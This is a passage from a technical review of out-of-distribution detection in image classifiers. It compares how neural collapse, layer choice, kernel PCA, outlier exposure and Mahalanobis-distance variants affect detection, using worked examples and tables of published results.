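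Both conditions are hard to meet. Training can make $\tau$ small for familiar images, but the proof holds only if it is also small for unfamiliar ones. Dietterich and Guyer found that unfamiliar objects activate the class features more weakly, which conflicts with the requirement that $\varepsilon$ be small. Yang and colleagues accept that the theorem is uninformative when the two groups differ strongly in the top directions.

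A simple case shows two further problems with the theorem. Suppose every familiar feature vector lies exactly on its class mean, and every unfamiliar one lies 0.1 away from a mean along a suppressed direction. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0 and 0.1, so $W_1$ is 0.1, but with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$ the formula gives an upper bound of 0.04. The squared term is right for squared distances, but for ordinary distances the proof supports only a bound that grows with $\tau$ rather than its square. The second problem matters more in practice. The theorem bounds only the gap between familiar and unfamiliar distances, while AUROC depends on the size of that gap relative to the spread of the scores. In this case the gap of 0.1 is small but separates the two groups perfectly, because every unfamiliar distance is larger than every familiar one.

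The Mahalanobis distance should still detect small gaps, since it divides each displacement by the usual spread in that direction. But Yang and colleagues argue that practical versions often add a constant to every variance to avoid dividing by values near zero. For example, the third feature of the small classifier has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an input with the value 1 contributes 100 to the squared distance. If training shrinks this feature tenfold for all inputs, the standard deviation becomes 0.01, the value becomes 0.1, and the contribution is still 100. With 0.01 added to the variance, the contribution is 50 before the shrinkage and about 1 after it. Scores based on the logits have a different problem, which is that the head barely responds to the suppressed directions.

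### More energy in the suppressed directions, but poor detection

The measurements seem at first to contradict the theory. Yang and colleagues divided each dataset into known and held-out classes in five ways and compared the average length of $z_\perp$ for familiar and unfamiliar images. The average was greater for unfamiliar images in 28 of the 30 splits of the severely collapsed datasets and in all 10 splits of the other two. The suppressed directions therefore contained a sign of unfamiliarity, yet many detectors performed badly.

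A consistent difference between averages can still be too small to separate individual images. A score can also fail to use the difference, and the results for separate datasets suggest that this happened often. Yang and colleagues follow the OpenOOD convention, so their FPR@95 is the percentage of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images came from other visual domains, the energy score flagged 70.7% of familiar colon slides, while the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 12.7%. For satellite images, the figures were 50.1% and 13.7%. Both scores used the same networks, so much of the energy score's failure came from how it weights the features rather than a complete loss of information.

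Training did remove some information, however. The clearest evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on many kinds of image. With its weights frozen, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged an average of 1.09% of familiar images as unfamiliar when the unfamiliar ones came from other domains. This error rate was 22.3% after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network on the labels of each single-style dataset. When the unfamiliar images were held-out classes from the same domain, fine-tuning instead reduced the error rate from 81.2% to 68.3%.

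The damage varied by dataset. After fine-tuning, the figure stayed below 0.2% for colon and kidney slides, but it rose from 0.7% to 37.3% for food, from 1.7% to 47.6% for yoga and from 7.2% to 59.8% for rocks. In the ResNet-50 measurements, rock was the least collapsed dataset and colon had the lowest rank per class, so the degree of collapse doesn't predict the damage well, at least across architectures. Image similarity may matter more, because most of the unfamiliar datasets contain photographs, which resemble pictures of food or rocks more than they resemble microscope slides.

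### Restoring the lost features with a teacher

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image they take the teacher's features, subtract their overall mean and remove the part that lies in the span of the teacher's centred class means. What remains, $u_{\text{dom}}$, describes how images differ apart from their class. A small extra network $h$ must predict it from the student's features $z$, and the loss becomes

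$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}\big)\big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. The student can't predict $u_{\text{dom}}$ without keeping features that the labels don't require. After training, Yang and colleagues discard both the teacher and $h$, so detection takes no more computation than before.

The table gives the average FPR@95 over the eight datasets for ResNet-50 students, again as the share of familiar images flagged. ViM combines the logits with the length of the low-variance part of the features.

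| Score | Other domains, standard training (%) | Other domains, with teacher (%) | Held-out classes, standard training (%) | Held-out classes, with teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |
| ViM | 26.43 | 15.65 | 70.12 | 60.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |
| Energy | 52.69 | 41.73 | 73.92 | 67.48 |
| MSP | 51.31 | 42.18 | 73.01 | 66.72 |

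On other domains, the teacher lowered the figure by 11.61 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 10.78 for ViM. Yang and colleagues report that it fell by 12.87 points for nearest neighbours, although the values in their table differ by 12.27. Classification accuracy rose on average but fell by 4.1 points on yoga.

The effective rank also rose, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon slides and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga, which fits the idea that the teacher reverses the collapse. But the teacher also contributes what it learned from a far wider range of images, and the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of higher rank. Separating them would require a way to raise the rank without a teacher. The students gained much less when they started from DINOv2 themselves, with the Mahalanobis figure falling only from 22.30% to 21.46%.

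The teacher alone detects images from other domains almost perfectly but detects held-out classes poorly. On colon slides, a detector using the teacher wrongly flagged 0.35% of familiar slides when set to catch 95% of images from other domains, but wrongly flagged all of them when set to catch 95% of the held-out tissue types. A feature that identifies tissue slides can distinguish them from photographs, but it can't reveal a new type of tissue.

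### When tighter classes make detection easier

Other experiments found that collapse pushes unfamiliar images into the emptied dimensions instead of onto the class means. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. At intervals during training they measured the cosine between each class mean and the mean feature vector of unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The cosines approached zero, so the unfamiliar mean became nearly perpendicular to the class means. Their score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the first $d$ principal components of the familiar features:

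$$S_{\text{NECO}} = \frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The score resembles the ratio in null space analysis but uses the directions of greatest variance instead of the row space of the weights. For vision transformers, the score is multiplied by the maximum logit.

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that under exact collapse and orthogonality the unfamiliar mean scores zero, but individual images can still have nonzero scores. For example, the vectors $(3,0,1)$ and $(-3,0,1)$ have the mean $(0,0,1)$, which is perpendicular to both class means of the small classifier, yet each vector scores 0.95 if $P$ keeps the first two features. A ResNet limits this cancellation because its penultimate features are never negative. The inner product of the unfamiliar mean with a class mean is then an average of non-negative inner products, one per image, and is zero only if they are all zero.

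The score did best when the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 88.6% on SVHN, compared with 77.3% for MSP. On CIFAR-10, whose objects resemble those in CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 70.3%, below MSP's 75.4%.

Liu and Qin build a detector, NCI, on the alignment between features and weights. If features gather at their class means and the means line up with the weight vectors, then $z - \mu$ must point along $w_c$ for the predicted class $c$. Their score measures how closely it does so and adds a term for the size of the features:

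$$S_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{(z-\mu)\cdot w_c}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert} + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The norm $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. Liu and Qin expect it to be smaller for unfamiliar images, because training has not pushed their features outwards into the regular arrangement of class means. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the first term alone gave an average AUROC of 84.4% and the full score 88.6%, compared with 81.6% for MSP. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the second term made no difference and the score reached 90.5%, below the 92.2% of nearest neighbours. Neither network had fully collapsed, so the detector needs only a tendency towards collapse.

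These results show that a detector can exploit the geometry of collapse, but they don't show that more collapse would improve detection. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) varied the amount of collapse within a network. They placed two layers with fixed weights between the encoder and the head to force the features into tight, evenly spaced clusters. They also added a loss that keeps the encoder's features spread out. On a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, a detector using the energy score accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar images when it used the collapsed features and 87.6% when it used the encoder's.

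Harun and colleagues also trained new classifiers to label the images in the unfamiliar datasets. The error was 41.9% with the encoder's features and 66.4% with the collapsed features. Collapse had removed much of the information that distinguishes one unfamiliar class from another, although it made unfamiliar images as a group easier to separate from familiar ones.

But the amount of collapse doesn't explain all their results. An ordinary VGG17 without the added parts accepted 94.9% of unfamiliar images, about as many as guessing would, although its features were more tightly clustered than the spread-out encoder's. On a small vision transformer, the full method reduced the share accepted from 90.2% to 83.2% while the clusters became slightly looser.

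### The CenterLoss result

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports that tightening each class's cluster of features makes out-of-distribution detection worse. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each training feature towards the centre of its class. Adding the penalty raised the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them from 2.5 to 7.5, but the average AUROC over house numbers, new CIFAR-100 classes and random noise fell from 94.83% to 93.66%.

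The evidence for harm is weak. Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a difference of 1.17 points could easily come from the random starting weights. The final score also came from a small network trained on house numbers and noise labelled as unfamiliar, so it is hard to tell how much the features contributed.

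The effect, if real, is compatible with the results of Harun and colleagues. Tighter clusters help only if the spread of familiar features shrinks more than their distance from unfamiliar ones. CenterLoss acts on the training images, but it changes an encoder that processes every image, so it may pull the features of unfamiliar images inwards too. This is less likely with varied training data, because the network then needs to keep more kinds of feature to tell the classes apart. The type of unfamiliar input also matters, since images of a new class from the same domain share more features with the known classes than images of house numbers do.

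The choice of score could also decide the outcome. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which doesn't depend on estimated variances. Ray used a Mahalanobis distance and suggests that very tight clusters make its covariance matrix unreliable. Ray also scaled every feature vector to length 1 and added 0.00001 to each variance. Because each vector has 512 features and length 1, the average variance per feature can't exceed about 0.002, so the added constant could be larger than the variance in the most compressed directions and hide small displacements there. Ray didn't test either explanation by changing the constant or the score.

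### Do earlier layers keep what the last layer loses?

Later layers can't recover information that an earlier one has lost, so a detector on an earlier layer could in principle do at least as well as one on the last. But in practice, the earlier detector has to find the useful signal among many more details, most of which also vary among familiar images.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to find the layer that best reveals unfamiliar inputs. For each layer, Abdelzad and colleagues averaged the activations of each channel and used the results to train a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around familiar examples only. They then kept the layer with the fewest detection errors. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same layer was best for all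 four unfamiliar datasets. The best layer differed between training datasets, but Abdelzad and colleagues concluded that it was always a low-level one. They used unfamiliar images to choose the layer, though not to learn the boundary.

Later work doesn't support a general preference for low layers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) applied the energy formula to the output of every layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The best layers for detecting new classes tended to be near the end of the network. The first layers also did well at detecting familiar objects altered by blur, noise and other corruptions, probably because such changes directly affect edges and local patterns.

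| Score | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Energy of the best hidden layer | 90.3 | 96.0 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.1 | 89.0 |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.8 | 86.2 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis | 66.5 | 87.6 |

The second row shows that the hidden layers contain useful information, but Guglielmo and Masana could identify the best layer only by using the unfamiliar test images. For some layers they also had to reverse the score, because unfamiliar images received the values expected for familiar ones. The methods in the last three rows combine the energies of all layers without this knowledge, and all three have lower averages than the logits. The Mahalanobis version still beat the logits on handwritten digits, by 99.1% to 94.3%, but it fell to 63.7% on photographs of places, where the logits reached 89.3%.

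Ray also compared using the last block of layers alone with using it together with an earlier block. Adding the earlier features raised AUROC on house numbers from 89.9% to 91.6% but barely changed it on new CIFAR-100 classes. This fits the idea that early layers retain texture and colour, but both figures come from single runs and the gain is close to the usual variation between runs.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, ran a broader test on seven kinds of network, with ImageNet as the familiar data. They passed each layer's features through the network's own final classification step and used the resulting confidence as the score. The last layer was usually the best single choice, and early layers did poorly. This may not contradict the results of Abdelzad and colleagues, who fitted a new detector to each layer. A classification step trained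 for the last layer may fail to use features that an earlier layer represents in another form, so its poor performance there doesn't show that the information is missing.

Averaging the scores of several layers helped some networks much more than others. It made little difference to vision transformers trained on labels, whose early layers gave nearly uniform class probabilities. It helped most with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class. Meza De la Jara and colleagues looked for a combination of layers whose scores for unlabelled familiar images were tightly concentrated, so they needed no unfamiliar images to choose the layers. For one version of CLIP, averaging the chosen layers' scores reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 42.3% to 30.7%.

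Even this gain depended on the unfamiliar data. With the same model, the share of textures accepted fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, while the share of scenes accepted from the SUN dataset rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The best combinations of layers changed with the familiar data but were similar across unfamiliar datasets. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found no set of layers that worked well everywhere.

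## Can the revealing directions be found without examples of unfamiliar inputs?

The best directions within a layer, like the best layer, may depend on the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues argue that this difficulty has no simple fix, because feature-based detectors measure only how unusual the features are and logit-based detectors measure only how uncertain the label is.

Probability theory gives this argument its strongest form. Let $p_{\text{ID}}(z)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(z)$ be the probability densities of familiar and unfamiliar feature vectors. The ratio

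$$S^*(z) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(z)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(z)}$$

has the highest AUROC that any function of $z$ can achieve. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also argue that this likelihood ratio is the principled basis for detection. But familiar data determine only the numerator.

Li and colleagues use a single feature to illustrate the problem. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values have mean 2 and the same spread. The ratio of the familiar density to the unfamiliar density is $e^{2-2z}$, so the best detector treats high values as unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 92%. A detector built from the familiar distribution alone would flag values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of 86%. If the unfamiliar mean were −2 instead, the familiar data would be the same, but the first detector's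 AUROC would fall to 8%.

Flagging both sides lowers AUROC by only six points here, but the loss grows with the number of features. Suppose there are 100 more independent features, each with the same normal distribution for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best detector ignores them and still reaches 92%, but a detector that uses distance from the familiar mean includes random variation from all 101 features, and its AUROC falls to about 58%.

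### What the features contain and what a detector uses

Li and colleagues looked for both missing information and badly chosen directions in four networks trained on ImageNet-1k: two ResNets and two vision transformers. To estimate how much information the features contain for detecting unfamiliar inputs, they trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on new images from both. They call the gap between the classifier's AUROC and 100% the irreducible error, and attribute it to indistinguishable features.

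To estimate how much badly chosen directions lower AUROC, they pooled the familiar and unfamiliar features and computed their principal components. They then applied the Mahalanobis distance to the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, keeping whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

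The chosen components did not transfer to other unfamiliar datasets. On the smaller vision transformer, Li and colleagues took the first 32 components from a pool of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new object classes. These components improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but considerably worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. This agrees with Lee and Kang's finding that detectors fitted to some unfamiliar datasets do less well on others.

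Some of the 10 points may not depend on seeing unfamiliar images. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in a ResNet-50's Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, even though the new matrix used no unfamiliar images. So part of the loss comes from how the distance weights directions. However, the original matrix described the familiar features better, so a choice based on those features alone would have favoured it.

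Out-of-distribution detection can fail because of the features themselves. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Along the first two principal components, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. Predicting the training labels hardly required features that distinguish cats from dogs. However, the two groups may still differ along the other components.

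Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of increasing size, the largest being the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2. Even with that network, the linear classifier had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six standard detectors did worse. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, MSP performed much better with those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k. But ImageNet-OOD also takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably trained on the classes that were meant to be new.

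### Uncertain labels and confident mistakes

Logit-based detectors also have trouble with familiar images whose labels are uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. The classifiers were more uncertain about these photographs than about other familiar images, which is reasonable. But logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

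A classifier can also be as confident about unfamiliar images as about familiar ones. This happened with the "Striped" category of the Textures dataset, where every logit-based score performed about as well as guessing. Striped is one of the worst cases. Over the whole of Textures, MSP on a ResNet-50 accepted 66% of images as familiar and the maximum logit accepted 54%, while guessing would accept 95%.

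Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Logit-based detectors accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of those from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. A detector meant only to prevent errors might be right to accept the SNLI pairs, though, because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data.

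Combining features with logits doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the logits are computed from the features. Li and colleagues tested a simple hybrid that adds the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. It helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, was no more consistent. These results are evidence against hybrids as a general solution, though the gains on textures show that the two kinds of score sometimes fail on different inputs.

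### Is the remaining error irreducible?

A nonlinear detector might separate groups that a linear one can't, so a linear classifier's performance is only a lower limit on what the best detector could achieve. Li and colleagues say that no feature-based method can remove the error left by their linear classifier, but their result doesn't show this.

Suppose that in the small classifier, familiar inputs of class 1 scatter symmetrically around $(4,0,0)$, and half of the unfamiliar inputs lie at $(4,0,1)$ and half at $(4,0,-1)$. Any linear score that ranks one unfamiliar group as unfamiliar ranks the other as familiar, so its AUROC is 50%. The Mahalanobis distance flags both groups easily because the third feature has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

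Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how much a nonlinear method can extract without unfamiliar examples. They start from the reconstruction error of ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which is the length of whatever lies outside the first $q$ components:

$$e(z) = \big\lVert (I - U_qU_q^\top)(z-\mu) \big\rVert$$

The columns of $U_q$ are the components, computed from familiar features. Kernel PCA first transforms the features nonlinearly and then applies the same formula. The transformation depends on a kernel, a measure of similarity between two feature vectors. Fang and colleagues use

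$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\gamma\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right\rVert^2\right)$$

which compares the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths. The constant $\gamma$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. To avoid comparing each input with more than a million training images, one version compares it with only 2,048 of them, called landmarks.

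The table gives averages over four unfamiliar datasets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Version | AUROC (%) | FPR@95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 57.5 | 84.4 |
| PCA after scaling each vector to length 1 | 83.9 | 58.4 |
| Kernel PCA, random landmarks | 87.2 | 49.9 |
| Kernel PCA, landmarks with the highest $S_{\text{energy}}$ | 83.8 | 58.2 |
| Kernel PCA, landmarks with the lowest $S_{\text{energy}}$ | 91.0 | 38.2 |

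Most of the improvement comes from removing differences in the length of the feature vectors. Fang and colleagues explain that these differences move the unfamiliar features away from the familiar mean, so subtracting that mean gives misleading projections. Another, simpler reason may be that a short vector tends to leave a short remainder, which looks like a good reconstruction.

The choice of landmarks also matters. Fang and colleagues expect training images with low energy scores, which are the least typical for the classifier, to lie near the boundary with unfamiliar inputs. Using these images as landmarks covers that region more densely, which allows a stricter threshold. They can therefore partly substitute for examples of unfamiliar inputs.

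But on a vision transformer, the low-energy version reached 88.9%, below the 90.7% of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Its results also depend strongly on $\gamma$, which Fang and colleagues say needs careful tuning. A good fit to familiar features doesn't guarantee good detection.

These results show that a poor detector can leave much of the available information unused. They don't show that the linear classifier underestimated how much information was available, because Fang and colleagues compared their method with other detectors, not with a classifier trained on unfamiliar images. The table also doesn't compare linear with nonlinear classification, since ordinary PCA error is already a nonlinear function of the features.

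*MOOD* (2026) makes that comparison for networks that predict the properties of materials, using linear classifiers and small neural networks trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar features. Their AUROCs differed by 2.3 points on average. On three of the five tasks, the linear classifiers did no better than guessing and the neural networks never exceeded 62.9%. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the information can be missing, but image classifiers may behave differently. Even the best possible classifier would show only how well the inputs can be separated at the layer it uses, and an earlier layer might contain more information.

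Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose unfamiliar data included a class from the training set. Correcting the error raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### New classes or a new appearance?

If unfamiliar test images come from a different source, a detector can score well by responding to their style, even if it can't recognise new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built the *ImageNet-OOD* dataset to separate these abilities. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They excluded broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert" for "ice cream", and all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to avoid lookalikes such as violins and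 violas.

They tested detectors on 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O, in the table below, also contains new classes, but its images come from a different source. The last column compares sketches of known classes with photographs of new ones. A detector meant to find new classes should rate the sketches as more familiar, which would give an AUROC above 50%.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O (%) | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD (%) | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD (%) |
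|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but has no advantage on ImageNet-OOD, where no other detector in the study beats MSP by as much as one point. The sketches look less familiar than the new classes under every score in the table, and the difference is largest under the feature-based scores.

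Distance from the training data does not seem to fully explain why some detectors pick out sketches more easily. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. They measured each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet image, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and another recent detector still detected the renditions more easily than the ImageNet-OOD images. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

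They also applied detectors to five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The detectors tended to rate blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, but their performance on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 50%. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that ignored directions behave like random features and therefore reveal unfamiliar inputs. Random features can respond to a change in appearance, but in this test they contained almost no sign of new classes.

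The maximum logit slightly outperformed MSP on ImageNet-OOD because it accepted more of the familiar images that the network misclassified. It separated these images from new classes better than MSP did (61.8% against 54.7%), but did slightly worse with familiar images that the network classified correctly (86.3% against 86.9%). Accepting more misclassified images helps a detector meant to find new classes but harms one meant to prevent errors.

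### Learning from substitute outliers

One reply to Li and colleagues is to supply the missing half of the ratio. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a second dataset of auxiliary outliers, which stand in for the unfamiliar inputs it may meet later. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

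The added term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for each outlier. Training can then preserve or create features that distinguish the outliers, even if those features aren't needed to predict the class labels.

Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using images of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. In another test, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

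RecOE, which Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced in November 2026, uses outliers to learn directions in feature space. It learns one subspace for familiar features and another for outliers, with bases $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{aux}}$. After scaling a feature vector to length 1, it computes the reconstruction error in each:

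$$E_j = \Big\lVert (I-U_jU_j^\top)\Big(\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\mu_j\Big)\Big\rVert^2 \qquad S_{\text{RecOE}} = E_{\text{aux}} - E_{\text{in}}$$

Here $j$ is either "in" or "aux", and $\mu_j$ is the mean of that group's scaled features. A familiar input should fit the familiar subspace better and so get a high score. Training adjusts the subspaces and the encoder together. It rewards a small error in an input's own subspace, penalises a small error in the other one, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions.

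On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, RecOE accepted 4.4% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 13.8% for ordinary outlier exposure. On ImageNet, with ImageNet-21K as the outliers, RecOE accepted 36.3% and ordinary outlier exposure 61.9%. Shen and colleagues also compared RecOE with an earlier version of kernel PCA, which accepted 48.6%. The later version with low-energy landmarks comes much closer to RecOE, although it uses no outliers. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR@95) on a ResNet-50 by these methods and by Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every vector to the same length.

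| Detector | Outliers | iNaturalist | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA, low-energy landmarks | No | 38.6 | 43.5 | 57.4 | 13.2 | 38.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 50.2 | 66.2 | 76.1 | 5.7 | 49.5 |
| RecOE | Yes | 7.9 | 30.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 36.3 |

RecOE and kernel PCA perform similarly on average, but RecOE is far better on plants and animals and far worse on textures. A likely reason is that its training outliers come from ImageNet-21K, which contains many living things but few images of bare surfaces.

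Shen and colleagues also report a large gain on near-OOD images. RecOE mistakes 41.2% of them for familiar images, against 63.3% for the next best method. This result is an average over SUN and Places, which contain photographs of scenes rather than new kinds of object from ImageNet's own source. A test closer to the latter case used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. There, RecOE had a lower AUROC than ordinary outlier exposure (80.8% against 85.8%), although it accepted fewer unfamiliar images at the usual threshold (63.6% against 69.2%). Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for unfamiliar distributions absent from training.

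RecOE changes the encoder as well as choosing directions, and the change accounts for much of its success. When Shen and colleagues froze the encoder and learned only the two subspaces, the detector accepted 46.8% of unfamiliar images on ImageNet. Kernel PCA accepted fewer without changing the encoder or using outliers.

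## Why does the same distance measure work on one network and fail on another?

The Mahalanobis distance can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs without any examples of them, but its performance varies widely between networks that classify about equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tests it on two transformers trained on ImageNet, with NINCO as the unfamiliar data. With a ViT-B16, which has 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the method accepted 31.3% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. With a SwinV2-B, which has 87.1% accuracy, it accepted 58.2%. The distance is calculated from a network's features using only the class means and a shared covariance matrix, so the difference must come from how each network arranges its features.

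### How low-variance directions help or hurt

The squared distance from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$ is a sum with one term for each principal direction of $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$:

$$d^2(z,\mu_c) = \sum_j t_j(z), \qquad t_j(z) = \frac{\big(u_j\cdot(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Each direction's term averages about 1 on the training features, so a direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with large variance. This helps if unfamiliar inputs stray unusually far in the low-variance directions. Otherwise, those directions add only random variation to the total.

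*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct feature vectors from familiar medical images, then measured the reconstruction errors. For each principal direction of these errors, it divided the average squared error on unfamiliar cell images by that on familiar tissue images. This ratio averaged 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance weights more heavily. Scoring the errors by Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 86.0% over five tests, compared with 81.6% for a similar detector that used their plain length.

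Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) simulated the opposite case in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their data had 1,024 independent features, and only the first was informative. Its mean was −1 for one class and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, while unfamiliar inputs had means of −3 and 3. This feature alone separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, since an unfamiliar input lies about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That adds about 64 to the squared distance, but a familiar input's squared distance across all 1,024 features is already about 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45, so the full distance had an AUROC of only 83%.

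Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar images had clearly larger distance terms than the familiar ones in the 120 directions of highest variance, and similar terms in the rest. The full distance had an AUROC of 75.0%. Keeping only the first 76 directions raised it to 79.7%, but they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the cutoff of 76. When Kamoi and Kobayashi split the components, the low-variance ones worked better, but their unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look far less like the training data.

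### Subtracting a class-blind distance

Ren and colleagues propose the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the marginal distance (the one that ignores class labels) from the usual distance to the nearest class. In terms of the two scores defined earlier,

$$S_{\text{rel}} = S_{\text{Maha}} - S_{\text{marginal}}$$

This compares how well the input fits one class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. The description of all the training data stands in for the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which is the unknown term in the likelihood ratio.

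The subtraction removes directions along which the class means don't differ. To see this, choose axes in which the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within classes. If $J_j$ is the Fisher ratio along axis $j$, the total variance there is $1+J_j$, and the squared coordinate enters the relative distance with weight

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+J_j} = \frac{J_j}{1+J_j}$$

If $J_j = 0$, axis $j$ adds the same term to both distances, and the terms cancel. If $J_j$ is large, the axis keeps nearly its full weight. With $C$ classes, at most $C-1$ axes have a Fisher ratio above zero, so a detector for CIFAR-100 depends on at most 99 directions.

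In the small classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first two features, only $(1,-1,0)$ survives.

| Feature vector | Squared distance to nearest class | Class-blind squared distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0,0)$ | 0 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| $(4,0,1)$ | 100 | 100.97 | −0.97 |
| $(5,1,0)$ | 8 | 8.97 | −0.97 |
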